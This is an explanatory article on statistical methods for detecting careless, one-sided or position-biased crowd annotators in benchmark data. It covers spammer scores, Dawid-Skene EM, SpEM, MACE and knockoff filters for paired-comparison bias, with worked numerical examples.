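- **Primary choice:** the next answer is always the preferred option, whatever the last one was.
- **Repeated pattern:** the next answer is always the opposite of the last one.
- **Random guessing:** the next answer is "yes" half the time, whatever the last one was.

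The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a worker's transition probabilities are from those of an ideal spammer. For one row of the transition table, it is Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the worker's distribution and Q is the spammer's. A small average over the two rows means that the worker resembles that kind of spammer. The divergence is infinite if the worker even once makes a transition that the ideal spammer never makes, so a small positive number has to replace the zeros in Q.

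An average can mislead when the rows disagree. Ba and colleagues give the example of a worker who chooses evenly after one answer but strongly prefers one option after the other answer, so half of the table looks like random guessing and half like primary choice. They therefore flagged a worker only if both rows fell below the cutoff.

The cutoffs came from a simulation of 30,000 spammers of each kind and 30,000 credible workers, and were set so that 5% of the credible workers would be flagged by mistake. The method missed 0.4% of the primary-choice spammers and 5% of the repeated-pattern spammers, but 82% of the random guessers. It flagged a worker as a random guesser only if their transition rates were within about three percentage points of 50%, whereas a true guesser's rates over 80 items typically differ from 50% by about eight points by chance. With 2,000 items, it still missed 44%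 of the guessers. The simulated items had balanced answers, so a credible worker's sequence also looked much like random guessing. The method did better when one answer was more common.

### Where to draw the line

Many benchmark builders choose a round number as the cutoff. Toledo and colleagues called their 80% rule "High Prior Analysis", where "prior" means an annotator's general tendency to say "yes". Of their three checks on annotators, it was the only one that used the answers about quality. The other two used a separate question about whether each argument was for or against the topic. One removed annotators who failed at least 20% of the test questions on this, and the other removed those whose agreement with other annotators, corrected for chance, was too low. After this filtering, they also dropped arguments with fewer than seven valid judgments, which left 5,300 of about 6,300.

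The rule only catches annotators who say "yes" too often. One who said "no" to every argument could pass it, and could stay in the dataset by answering the for-or-against question well. The rule also uses the same threshold for short and long jobs. If a careful annotator would recommend 70% of arguments in the long run, the chance of reaching 80% is about 24% over 20 arguments but only about 0.1% over 200. A rule based on a share therefore needs a minimum number of labels. CRAN's *Getting started with resquin*, a guide to another R package, makes a similar point about missing answers. Someone who gives ten identical answers can get the same straight-lining score as someone who gives two and skips the other eight, though there is much more evidence against the first.

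Cutoffs from other studies are not much safer. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* cites a recommendation to suspect anyone whose longest run is more than seven. That cutoff would flag even the average attentive person in *More than just noise*, where the longest run averaged 9.3 among people who passed an attention check and 15.2 among those who failed it. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* states that no threshold applies everywhere, partly because run lengths depend on how similar the items are.

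Other rules compare workers with one another. *Variability and stability of autistic traits in the general population* excluded people who were more than two standard deviations from the average on any of four measures. Of 3,428 participants, this removed 55 for long runs and 128 for low variability. The other two measures looked for inconsistent answers and brought the total to 602, or 18%. Adding measures can catch more kinds of carelessness, but each one also adds false exclusions.

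The two-standard-deviation rule also fails when there are many bad workers, because they shift the average and widen the spread. If a fifth or more of the crowd straight-lines and everyone else has the same moderate share, no straight-liner will be more than two standard deviations from the average. *Understanding Psychological Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic Through ESM Data* used quartiles, which a few extreme people affect less. It flagged variability more than three times the interquartile range below the 25th percentile, separately for each questionnaire.

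Biemann and colleagues sort Laz.R scores from highest to lowest and use the kneedle algorithm to find the bend in the curve where its steep drop levels off. Among 874,434 people who answered 50 personality questions, the bend came at 6.4%. In a survey of paid workers that the researchers made tedious to provoke careless answers, it came at 18.3%. They advise inspecting the people above the cutoff before removing them. The method needs a large crowd to give a smooth curve. A bend also does not prove that the people above it are careless, since some may have been given more lopsided sets of items.

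A builder can also look for the point at which the answers stop making sense. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* compared ratings of feeling anxious and feeling relaxed, which should usually move in opposite directions. In questionnaires where the standard deviation of the answers was 0.5 or less, the two ratings had a positive correlation of 0.94. These made up 1.2% of the completed questionnaires, and a cutoff of 1 would have covered 10.1%. A benchmark builder could similarly plot workers' accuracy on gold questions against their top share and find where accuracy drops sharply.

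Every measure misses some careless responses, so *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* recommends applying several in series, each for the kind of carelessness it detects best. Ba and colleagues combined their Markov measure with speed. Of 160 Mechanical Turk workers who judged whether two photographs showed the same person, the Markov measure flagged 29, and 18 of those were also faster than average.

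Ba and colleagues gave a similar task to 152 airport security officers, who volunteered without pay. The measure flagged 13 of them. Eight of the 13 (5% of all the officers) were flagged as primary-choice spammers, which is about the share the cutoff was set to flag by mistake. Only three of the eight remained when officers also had to be faster than average to be flagged. The researchers think the flagged officers were probably not real spammers, because training and experience had made them consistent at the task.

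## How can a one-sided worker be told apart from a lopsided set of questions?

A worker who answers "yes" to nearly every question may not be reading them, or may have received a set in which nearly every correct answer is "yes". Both cases produce similar tallies, so a benchmark builder has to compare how often the worker says "yes" when the correct answer is "yes" and when it is "no". A careful worker says "yes" less often when the correct answer is "no", while a worker who isn't reading says it equally often either way.

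### The trouble with accuracy

Raw accuracy doesn't show whether a worker is one-sided. If "yes" is correct for 72% of the items, a worker who always says "yes" is more accurate than one who reads every item and gets 70% right on both the "yes" items and the "no" items. A benchmark builder who chose between them by raw accuracy would therefore keep the one-sided worker.

Accuracy blends two rates that are better kept apart. Sensitivity, written α, is the share of truly positive items that a worker labels positive. Specificity, written β, is the share of truly negative items that the worker labels negative. If p is the base rate of "yes", then:

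accuracy = αp + β(1 − p)

A worker who always says "yes" has α = 1 and β = 0, so this worker's accuracy is simply p.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose label doesn't depend on the correct answer. On yes/no questions, such a person is as likely to say "yes" when "no" is correct as when "yes" is. The chance of a "yes" is α on positive items and 1 − β on negative ones, so for a spammer α = 1 − β, or α + β − 1 = 0. They square this quantity to get a score for each worker:

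S = (α + β − 1)²

A perfect worker scores 1. A worker who always says "yes" scores (1 + 0 − 1)² = 0, and so does a worker who flips a coin, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula. The table compares the score with accuracy for some invented workers.

| Worker | α | β | Accuracy, 50% "yes" items | Accuracy, 72% "yes" items | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 1 | 0 | 50% | 72% | 0 |
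| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Says "yes" at random 72% of the time | 0.72 | 0.28 | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Careful, often wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% | 70% | 0.16 |
| Careful, generous | 0.95 | 0.60 | 78% | 85% | 0.30 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Saboteur | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

On the 72% set, the generous worker says "yes" to about 80% of the items, which is the cutoff Toledo and colleagues used to exclude workers. Yet this worker's labels are the best in the table after the perfect worker's, leaving aside the saboteur. The saboteur gets the maximum score because of the squaring, which Raykar and Yu intended because a builder who spots a saboteur can reverse the answers.

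A low score means that a worker's labels carry little information, but it doesn't show why. Raykar and Yu count as spammers both people who never looked at the items and people who misunderstood the instructions. One of their datasets came from 33 volunteers who judged whether Irish news articles were positive, negative or irrelevant. The organizers remembered one low-scoring volunteer as a "quirky annotator" who had argued at length about what the question meant and had changed his approach at least once. He was hardly careless, though his labels may still have been of little use.

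The tallies that Yang and colleagues published aren't enough to calculate this score. Worker 1 chose A or B for 81% of answers. If 60% of the items deserved an A or a B, that tally is equally consistent with a worker who ignored the items completely (α = 0.81, β = 0.19, S = 0) and one who recognized every positive item and nearly half of the negative ones (α = 1, β = 0.475, S = 0.23). To find out which, Yang and colleagues would have to compare Worker 1's answers, item by item, with labels that didn't depend on Worker 1.

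### More than two options

With more options, a confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity. It has one row for each correct answer, and the row gives the probability of each label the worker might choose. A spammer's rows are all the same. Raykar and Yu give this example for three options:

| Correct answer | Labels it 1 | Labels it 2 | Labels it 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
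| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

This worker prefers option 1 but chooses it just as often when it is wrong. The general score measures how much the rows differ. If α_ck is the probability of label k when the correct answer is c, and there are K options:

S = 1/(K(K − 1)) × Σ (α_ck − α_c′k)²

The sum runs over every pair of rows c and c′ and every label k. The score is again 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect worker, and with two options it reduces to the earlier formula.

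Worker 3 in the table from Yang and colleagues chose B for 72% of answers and C for 26%. If those choices had nothing to do with the items, S would be 0. A cautious worker could also avoid the ends of the scale but still give information about the correct answer, by choosing B whenever it was A or B, and C whenever it was C or D. Four of the six pairs of rows would then differ, each contributing 2 to the sum, and S would be 8/12, or 0.67.

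### What one label is worth

Bayes' rule gives another way to see why a constant answer is worthless. Before anyone labels an item, the odds that its correct answer is "yes" are p/(1 − p). A worker's label changes them as follows:

log(new odds) = log(P(label | "yes" is correct) / P(label | "no" is correct)) + log(p/(1 − p))

A worker who always says "yes" gives that label with probability 1 whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and the label doesn't change the odds that the true answer is "yes". A worker who flips a coin also has a ratio of 1, because the probability of either label is 0.5 in both cases.

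The generous worker's labels do change the odds that an item is positive. A "yes" is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, times as likely on a positive item as on a negative one. A "no" is stronger evidence because this worker rarely gives it to a positive item, which makes it 12 times as likely on a negative one (0.60/0.05). On the set where 72% of items are positive, a "yes" raises the probability from 72% to 86%, and a "no" lowers it to 18%.

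### Estimating the rates without gold questions

Calculating α and β seems to require the correct answers, which are what the builder hired the workers to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this. They were interested in errors in patient records, where nobody may know a patient's true response. Their method estimates the workers' error rates and the true answers together, by going back and forth between the two. EM stands for expectation–maximization, which they call a "slow but sure" procedure. As Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024), in *Peerannot*, set it out, it has four steps:

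1. Guess the correct answers from the workers' votes.
2. Treating those guesses as true, calculate the base rates and each worker's confusion matrix.
3. Treating those rates as true, use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each correct answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop improving.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Yuri label six items, and Yuri says "yes" to everything. The starting guess for each item is the share of workers who said "yes" to it.

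| Item | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Yuri | Starting guess | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | 75% | 97% | over 99% |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | 50% | 31% | 5% |

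A majority vote can't settle item 6. In step 2, the starting guesses add up to 3.75 positive items out of 6, so the estimated base rate is 62.5%. The other 2.25 items count as negative. Ana said "yes" to items 1, 2 and 3, which make up 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75 of the 3.75 positive items, so her sensitivity is 0.73. She said "no" to items 4, 5 and 6, which make up 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2 of the 2.25 negative items, so her specificity is 0.89. Ben gave the same answers, so his rates are the same. Sensitivity and specificity are 0.67 and 0.78 for Cleo, and 1 and 0 for Yuri.

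Step 3 compares two explanations of the votes on item 6. Each is the base rate multiplied by the probability of each worker's vote, in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Yuri:

- "Yes" is correct: 0.625 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.67 × 1 = 0.030
- "No" is correct: 0.375 × 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.22 × 1 = 0.066

The probability of "yes" is 0.030/(0.030 + 0.066), or about 31%. Yuri contributes a factor of 1 to both lines, so his vote doesn't change the result. Another round raises the estimates for Ana and Ben, who agree with the new guesses more often than Cleo does, and the probability drops to 5%.

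Yuri's rates would have come out as 1 and 0 from any starting guess that allowed some chance of "no". A worker who always says "yes" says it both to the items that currently count as positive and to those that count as negative. The method therefore discounts a truly constant worker from the first round, and he affects the results only through the starting guess. Without Yuri, item 6 would have started at 33% instead of 50%.

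### Removing spammers step by step

Dawid and Skene's method gives spammers little weight but doesn't remove anyone. A builder could run it and then drop everyone whose α + β − 1 is close to zero, but would have to choose the cutoff. Raykar and Yu's algorithm, SpEM, estimates from the data how strongly to suspect each worker.

SpEM starts from a prior, an assumption about a worker's rates before the labels come in. The prior is proportional to exp(−λ(α + β − 1)²/2), which is highest for spammers. Each worker has a separate λ, and the larger it is, the more firmly the prior pulls that worker's estimated rates toward α + β = 1. After each run of the EM steps, the algorithm sets a new λ:

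λ = δ / ((α + β − 1)² + σ)

σ is roughly the uncertainty in the estimate of α + β, and δ is a correction that approaches 1 as λ grows. If a worker's α + β − 1 is 0.5, λ can't exceed 4. If it is near zero, the tiny denominator makes λ large, which pulls the estimate of α + β − 1 closer to zero and makes λ larger still. Once λ exceeds a tenth of the number of items the worker labeled, SpEM removes the worker and estimates the true labels again without them.

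Raykar and Yu tested this in simulations with five good workers, whose α and β were between 0.65 and 0.85, and up to 100 spammers. With 100 items, SpEM caught almost 90% of the spammers. Ordinary EM caught about 40% when workers were classed as spammers if their α + β − 1 was within 0.05 of zero. SpEM's labels were also somewhat more accurate, mainly when more than 70% of the crowd were spammers.

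The gap between 90% and 40% is probably due largely to how narrow that rule is. With 50 positive and 50 negative items, a coin-flipper's α + β − 1 varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.10, even if the correct answers are known, so only 38% of coin-flippers would be within 0.05 of zero. A wider band would have caught more of them but also wrongly excluded more workers. For a worker who always says "yes", α + β − 1 is exactly zero, so either method should catch fixed spam more easily than random spam.

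On real data from Mechanical Turk, removing workers made almost no difference to the accuracy of the labels once the model had weighted them:

| Task | Workers removed by SpEM | Majority vote | Ordinary EM | SpEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two blue birds is in the picture? | 11 of 39 | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 12 of 164 | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Which of two events came first? | 3 of 76 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
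| Is a headline's emotion positive or negative? | 1 of 38 | 80% | 86% | 86% |

Modeling the workers helped most on the bird task. All 39 workers labeled all 108 pictures, so the models had plenty of evidence about each person. For the headlines, Raykar and Yu also measured how often a truly positive item ranked above a truly negative one. Majority vote did best on this measure, scoring 0.94 to SpEM's 0.90.

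### A worker who either knows or spams

With four answer options, a full confusion matrix has 12 numbers to estimate for each worker, since the last entry in each row follows from the others. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model that needs only four. On each item, a worker gives the correct answer with probability θ, and otherwise draws a label from a personal distribution, ξ, that does not depend on the item. A worker who always chooses the first option has a θ of 0 and a ξ with all its weight on that option, while one who clicks at random also has a θ of 0 but an even ξ.

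MACE's θ determines the spammer score S. If a worker who is spamming says "yes" with probability q, then α = θ + (1 − θ)q and β = θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q), so α + β − 1 = θ and S = θ². The generous worker from the first table has α + β − 1 = 0.55, so in MACE's terms this person knows the answer 55% of the time and otherwise says "yes" about 89% of the time.

On yes/no questions, MACE and a confusion matrix describe workers equally well, except for saboteurs, who would need a negative θ. With more options, a confusion matrix can represent and correct some consistent mistakes that MACE has to treat as spamming, such as a careful worker always labeling "maybe yes" items "yes". Hovy and colleagues accepted this limitation because a model with many parameters can fit coincidences in the data.

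The researchers tested MACE on three Mechanical Turk datasets with expert answers, including the sentence and event tasks in the table above. Its labels were 93% accurate on the sentences and 94% on the events, compared with 90% and 93% for majority vote. On the third dataset, which asked for the meaning of a word, both methods reached 99% because nearly all the workers were almost always right. When the researchers kept only the 90% of items on which the model was most confident, its accuracy rose to 95% on the sentences and 97% on the events.

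MACE did better at ranking workers. With a prior favoring values of θ near 0 or 1, its estimate of each worker's θ had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with the worker's actual accuracy on all three datasets. A worker's average agreement with the others gave correlations between 0.73 and 0.81. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, gave 0.70 and 0.80 on the first two datasets but only 0.13 on the third, where one answer dominated. However, these comparisons used raw accuracy, which overrates workers who always pick a common answer.

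Hovy and colleagues also simulated crowds of 20 in which the good workers were right 95% of the time and the rest either clicked at random or always chose the first label. MACE needed fewer good workers than majority vote did to recover the correct answers. Workers who always chose the first label made the correct answers harder to recover than random clickers did, because they agreed with one another.

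### Exclude, down-weight or correct?

Once a builder has estimates of α and β, they can weight each answer by how much evidence it provides. In the log-odds formula, a worker's "yes" adds log(α/(1 − β)) and a "no" subtracts log(β/(1 − α)). Using natural logarithms, the generous worker's "yes" adds 0.87 and a "no" subtracts 2.48. For the careful worker who is right 70% of the time, both figures are 0.85. For a saboteur who is right only 10% of the time, both are −2.20, so the formula treats each answer as evidence for the opposite answer. A "yes" from the worker who always says "yes" adds 0.

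Builders can correct the answers of a biased but attentive worker, such as the generous worker, because the bias distorts a real signal in a known way. Excluding this worker would lose that signal, which is why Raykar and Yu left biased workers alone. No adjustment can recover a signal from a worker whose answers never depended on the items.

The small differences between SpEM and ordinary EM suggest that, if the builder uses a model of this kind, excluding a constant worker from a finished dataset changes the labels very little. Hovy and colleagues prefer to keep all workers and weight them. They warn that repeatedly removing the worker who agrees least with the others will always raise agreement, until only one worker is left and agreement is perfect.

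Excluding one-sided workers does more good if the builder plans to take a majority vote, which counts every label equally. It also saves money while the job is still running, because the builder can stop paying for uninformative labels. Even in these cases, the builder should be fairly sure of the estimates before excluding anyone.

Some models that weight workers still give weight to a constant worker. They describe each person by a single ability, taking account of how hard each item is but assuming that the worker is equally likely to be right whichever answer is correct. GLAD, which Lefort and colleagues include in their software, is one of these. On a set where 72% of the answers are "yes", such a model can have the same problem as raw accuracy. It can rate an always-yes worker as 72% accurate whichever answer is correct, and so count each "yes" as evidence of 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6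 to 1. Two such workers would move an item from even odds to 87% "yes".

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE, GLAD and several models of worker ability and question difficulty on six datasets with known answers. Models of ability and difficulty came first on four of the six, but by small margins, and the best choice depended on the dataset. The versions that also gave each worker a confusion matrix were the most stable. Those versions and Dawid and Skene's method did especially well on photographs of similar-looking animals, where it matters which species a worker mixes up.

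### When the models fail

All of these methods need enough labels from each worker. In the event task, half of the workers labeled 16 items or fewer. If 72% of the answers were "yes", a worker with 16 items would see only about four or five "no" items, and their specificity would be estimated from those alone. Luck can then make a spammer look valuable. Suppose someone labels ten items, three of which deserve a "no", and says "no" once at random. There is a 30% chance that the "no" lands on one of those three, which makes the worker's estimated sensitivity 1. The formula then counts any "no" from this person as certain proof that the correct answer is "no". Hovy and colleagues avoid such extremes by adding a small constant to the counts before calculating rates.

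In an earlier paper, *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, Raykar and Yu recalculated each worker's score on 100 random resamples of the data and ranked workers by the lower end of the 95% interval. Workers with few labels have wide intervals, so they rank low until there is more evidence. This is a sensible way to award bonuses, but the upper end would be safer for deciding whom to exclude, because it would spare workers who might still turn out to be good.

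Having few labels per item causes similar trouble. Lefort and colleagues studied LabelMe, a set of scene photographs with at most three labels each, and found its workers hard to rank. An image classifier they trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's method was right on 81% of the test images, compared with 86% for one trained on majority votes.

A lopsided set makes one-sided workers harder to identify, because one of the two rates is then estimated from very few items. In Raykar and Yu's simulations, majority vote beat both ordinary EM and SpEM when positive items were rare. If the correct answer to every item a worker sees is "yes", nobody can tell a perfect worker from one who always says "yes", because their labels are identical.

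Large numbers of spammers can spoil the starting guess. If four workers always say "yes" and three are careful, a majority vote labels every item "yes", the estimated base rate is 100%, and Bayes' rule can never change any item's label. Starting from vote shares, as in the example with Yuri, avoids this because items with more "no" votes start with a lower probability of "yes". But swapping "yes" and "no" in all the true labels, and treating every good worker as a saboteur, would still fit the data equally well. Wullschleger and colleagues describe this symmetry in some of their models and handle it by choosing a good starting point, which in practice means trusting that most of the crowd is right. Hovy and colleagues found that MACE did worse with a prior than without one when most of the crowd were spammers.

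Spam that matches the most common answer is hard to detect for a related reason. When many workers mostly answer "yes", they could be spammers or competent people working on items that mostly deserve a "yes", and the model can distinguish the two only by using the few "no" items. *Balancing Quality and Variation* reports that MACE overrated simulated fixed spammers on a survey where most questions had the same most common answer.

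The models also assume that workers make their mistakes independently. If several people copy from one another or use the same automated tool, a model counts their shared errors as separate evidence. Even similar habits can make the estimates less efficient. Lefort and colleagues simulated 200 tasks with five options and 30 workers. When every worker had a different pattern of errors, Dawid and Skene's method was 89% accurate and majority vote 77.5%. When 24 of the workers shared the error patterns of the other six, the figures were 75.5% and 71%. A version that sorted the workers into ten groups, with one confusion matrix for each, reached 81.5%. These are single simulations, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

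Finally, all these models assume that each item has a correct answer. When annotators give opinions, as in Toledo and colleagues' task, there may be no correct answer. The "true label" that a model infers is then close to the majority's taste, and a careful annotator with unusual taste gets a low score. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their estimates of ability could be biased against annotators with valid minority views.

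## How is a habit of clicking left or right detected in paired comparisons?

In a paired comparison, a worker sees two items side by side and picks the better one. If the benchmark's builder assigns the sides at random, a careful worker should click left about half the time, so the simplest check is to count each worker's left and right clicks. The builder can also fit a model that accounts for which items each worker saw, or show some pairs twice with the sides swapped.

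### Why the sides should be random

When benchmark builders randomize which item appears on the left, they know that workers with no side habit should choose "left" about 50% of the time, whereas on yes/no questions they usually have to estimate the base rate of "yes". The 50% rate holds even for workers who often misjudge which item is better, because their mistakes fall equally on both sides.

Randomizing which item appears on the left also limits the harm that one-sided workers do. Someone who always clicks left will then pick each item in a pair half the time, so their votes are random with respect to the items. If 70% of careful workers prefer item A to item B, and a fifth of the votes come from people who always click left, A's share drops to 66%, so A stays ahead by a smaller margin.

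Neither advantage holds if the better items are mostly on one side. *PerSo* (2026), a persuasion benchmark, reports how often its human annotators chose the first option, but warns against interpreting the figures as position bias because the correct answer was second in most of the items they saw. That imbalance would also have made an annotator who always clicked the second option look accurate.

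For some language-model preference datasets, researchers have reported how the whole crowd's choices split between the two sides. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected preferences on more than 40,000 pairs of responses, scored from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The average was −0.003 overall and −0.128 on programming questions, the most lopsided subset. They note that even a slight lean could arise because some models appeared more often on one side. In *Polyrating* (2024), Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev analyzed human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Position had an effect of about 2.7 rating points, compared with a gap of 50 points between the first-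 and tenth-ranked models.

These averages are reassuring about the rankings, but they don't show that individual workers are unbiased. If 5% of a crowd always clicks left and 5% always clicks right, the overall split is still even.

### A bias term for each worker

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, proposed a model that estimates each worker's position bias and the quality of the items together:

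answer = left item's score − right item's score + worker's position bias + noise

For a simple choice, the answer is 1 if the worker clicks left and −1 if the worker clicks right. A positive bias means a preference for the left, and the model assumes that most workers have a bias of zero.

Suppose a worker clicks left on 15 of 20 pairs, so the average answer is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. If the items on the two sides were equally good on average, the estimated bias is 0.5. But if the items on the left happened to score 0.3 higher on average, the estimate falls to 0.2. Counting clicks alone would give the same result in both cases.

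Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of biased worker. "Bad" workers always click one side without looking, and may be bots. "Ugly" workers click one side when they are tired or can't decide, but answer normally when one item is clearly better. The model describes the "ugly" workers' habit only roughly, because it adds the same bias to every pair, easy or hard.

Chance alone would give nearly every worker an estimated bias slightly different from zero. To find the larger biases, the researchers first force every estimate to zero, then gradually relax the constraint. The workers whose answers are hardest to explain without a bias tend to get a nonzero estimate first. Relaxing the constraint too far would flag careful workers, and it is hard to know when to stop.

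### Using decoys to limit false accusations

Xu and colleagues use a knockoff filter to decide where to stop. For each worker's bias term, they add to the model a decoy variable that has the same statistical relationships with the other variables as the real term but doesn't correspond to anything the worker did. They then relax the constraint on the real terms and the decoys together and record which of each pair gets a nonzero estimate first.

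If a worker is unbiased, the real term and the decoy are equally likely to come first. If the worker is biased, the real term should usually come first. The number of workers whose decoy comes first therefore estimates how many unbiased workers have a real term that came first by chance. Suppose that, at some stopping point, the real term has come first for 40 workers and the decoy for four. If those 40 workers were flagged, about four of them, or 10%, would probably be wrongly flagged. Xu and colleagues flagged as many workers as they could while keeping this estimated share at or below 10%.

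The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged workers who are not biased. Testing each worker at the 5% significance level doesn't control this rate. In a crowd of 300 careful workers and 20 biased ones, about 15 careful workers would fail the test by chance, and they would make up at least 43% of those flagged.

The filter's limit applies on average over many datasets, so any one list can contain more mistakes. The limit is also weaker for short lists. The basic version's guarantee adds ten to the number of flagged workers before calculating the share of false accusations, which for a list of six would permit an average of 1.6 false accusations, or 27%. A stricter version removes this allowance, but with a 10% limit it flags either nobody or at least ten people.

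### What the filter found

The researchers first tested the method on 150 simulated workers, 50 of them biased. The unbiased workers made mistakes on 10% to 40% of pairs, and position affected the biased workers' answers with a probability of 10% to 40%. Over 100 runs, the method found an average of 48.4 to 50 of the 50 biased workers, depending on the settings. Between 9.7% and 12.6% of the workers it flagged were unbiased, close to the 10% target.

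They then applied it to real data. The last column of this table comes from counting the click tallies they published.

| Question | Workers | Average comparisons per worker | Flagged | Flagged workers who clicked only one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which person is older? | 94 | 149 | 17 | 3 |
| Which text is harder to read? | 346 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| Which college is more attractive? | 340 | 26 | 36 | 18 |

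Nobody knows which of these workers were really biased, so the results can't confirm the 10% rate. The age task offers an indirect check because the researchers knew the correct order of the photographs. Correcting for the flagged workers' bias changed the order of some closely matched photographs and brought the ranking closer to the correct order.

Some of the flagged workers had only a slight lean. One person in the college task clicked left on 253 of 577 pairs, or 44%. Chance would rarely produce a lean that large over so many pairs, but being six percentage points from an even split does little harm when the sides are assigned at random. Another worker clicked left on 13 of 22 pairs. Someone flipping a coin would get a split at least that uneven about half the time.

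### Would a simple threshold work as well?

Xu and colleagues argue that a cutoff on the share of left clicks isn't enough. For example, two workers in the reading task each clicked left on all six pairs. Worker 69 agreed with the crowd's overall ranking on three pairs and Worker 57 on five, and the filter flagged only Worker 69.

The comparison with the ranking adds information, but six clicks are too few to settle either case. Suppose that 2% of workers always click left, that the rest pick the better item 80% of the time, and that the overall ranking is correct. Bayes' rule then gives an 83% chance that Worker 69 always clicks left and a 24% chance that Worker 57 does. That leaves about a one-in-six chance that Worker 69 was careful but unlucky. The overall ranking is also uncertain, which weakens the evidence.

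The filter also flagged three people in the college task who had made only one, two and three comparisons. Anyone who makes a single comparison has clicked one side 100% of the time, so that isn't evidence of a habit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flagged workers may be good, since the method allows a small share of mistakes. That is a reasonable defense of the list as a whole, but it doesn't justify rejecting a particular person's work after one click.

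A basic statistical test would have flagged most of the same workers. Of the 36 workers flagged in the college task, 29 have a left-right split that differs from 50% at the 5% significance level. The other seven include the three with almost no clicks. The paper's tables don't include tallies for the unflagged workers, so the number of them that the test would also have flagged is unknown. With 340 workers, it could be up to about 17 by chance alone.

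In a long job with randomized sides, counting left and right clicks for each worker who has done a minimum number of comparisons will probably catch the workers who do the most damage. The model is more useful for detecting moderate leans, especially if the better items may not have been evenly divided between the sides.

### When the form favors one side

Xu and colleagues also studied a task in which workers compared the quality of images. They published the tallies for the comparisons based on one original image, for which the filter flagged 20 workers. All 20 favored the left button, and 13 never clicked right, though each made between 11 and 96 comparisons. The researchers then checked the crowdsourcing platform and found that the left button was selected by default. They concluded that this had tempted some lazy workers to cheat.

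These workers chose the left because that button was selected by default, but they were probably still careless, since a careful worker would have switched to the right-hand button about half the time. Without the default, they might have clicked at random, which would have made them harder to find. It is still better to start with neither button selected, so that nobody can submit an answer without making a choice.

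A form can also make one side easier to choose without preselecting it. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming tool that shows two code suggestions, one above the other, in random order. Programmers press Tab to accept the top one and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. The 1,642 users chose the top suggestion in 86% of their 11,604 votes.

The top suggestion would get 86% of the votes if people cast 72% of them for it without considering the bottom one and the other 28% split evenly. A model that wins 70% of the votes where people consider both suggestions would then win only about 56% of all votes. Randomizing the order keeps the comparison fair to both models, but the builders need many more votes to tell them apart.

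The users were not necessarily careless. They took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion and nine to accept the bottom one, and Chi and colleagues consider even six seconds too long for an automatic keypress. When the two suggestions were similar, people who chose the bottom one took longer, as they would if they were comparing them, but people who chose the top one did not. They may have read the first suggestion, found it good enough and gone back to work, which is satisficing but also a sensible way to use a coding tool. Excluding every user who leaned toward the top would have removed much of the crowd.

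*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused these data but kept only the votes for the second suggestion, since those users had probably looked at both. This discards most of the votes, including some careful ones, but it doesn't favor any model if each was equally likely to appear second. Anyone using the filtered data as a test should shuffle the sides again, because otherwise a system that always chose the second suggestion would get a perfect score.

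### Keeping a biased worker's labels

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, object that Xu and colleagues discard all of a biased worker's labels, including good ones from people who are biased only when confused or tired. This isn't quite what the earlier paper describes, because its last step recalculates the item scores with an estimated bias for each flagged worker, so their labels still count. The correction is crude, though. Once the model subtracts the bias of someone who always clicks left, that person's answers show no preference, and the model counts them as evidence that the items are about equally good.

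Bugakova and colleagues' own model, factorBT, treats each answer as either a judgment of the items or a reaction to something irrelevant, such as position:

P(left) = g × P(left item wins on merit) + (1 − g) × P(worker reacts by clicking left)

Here g is the probability that the worker judges the items. The Bradley–Terry model gives an item's chance of winning on merit, based on the difference between the two items' scores. The structure resembles MACE, where a worker either knows the answer or spams.

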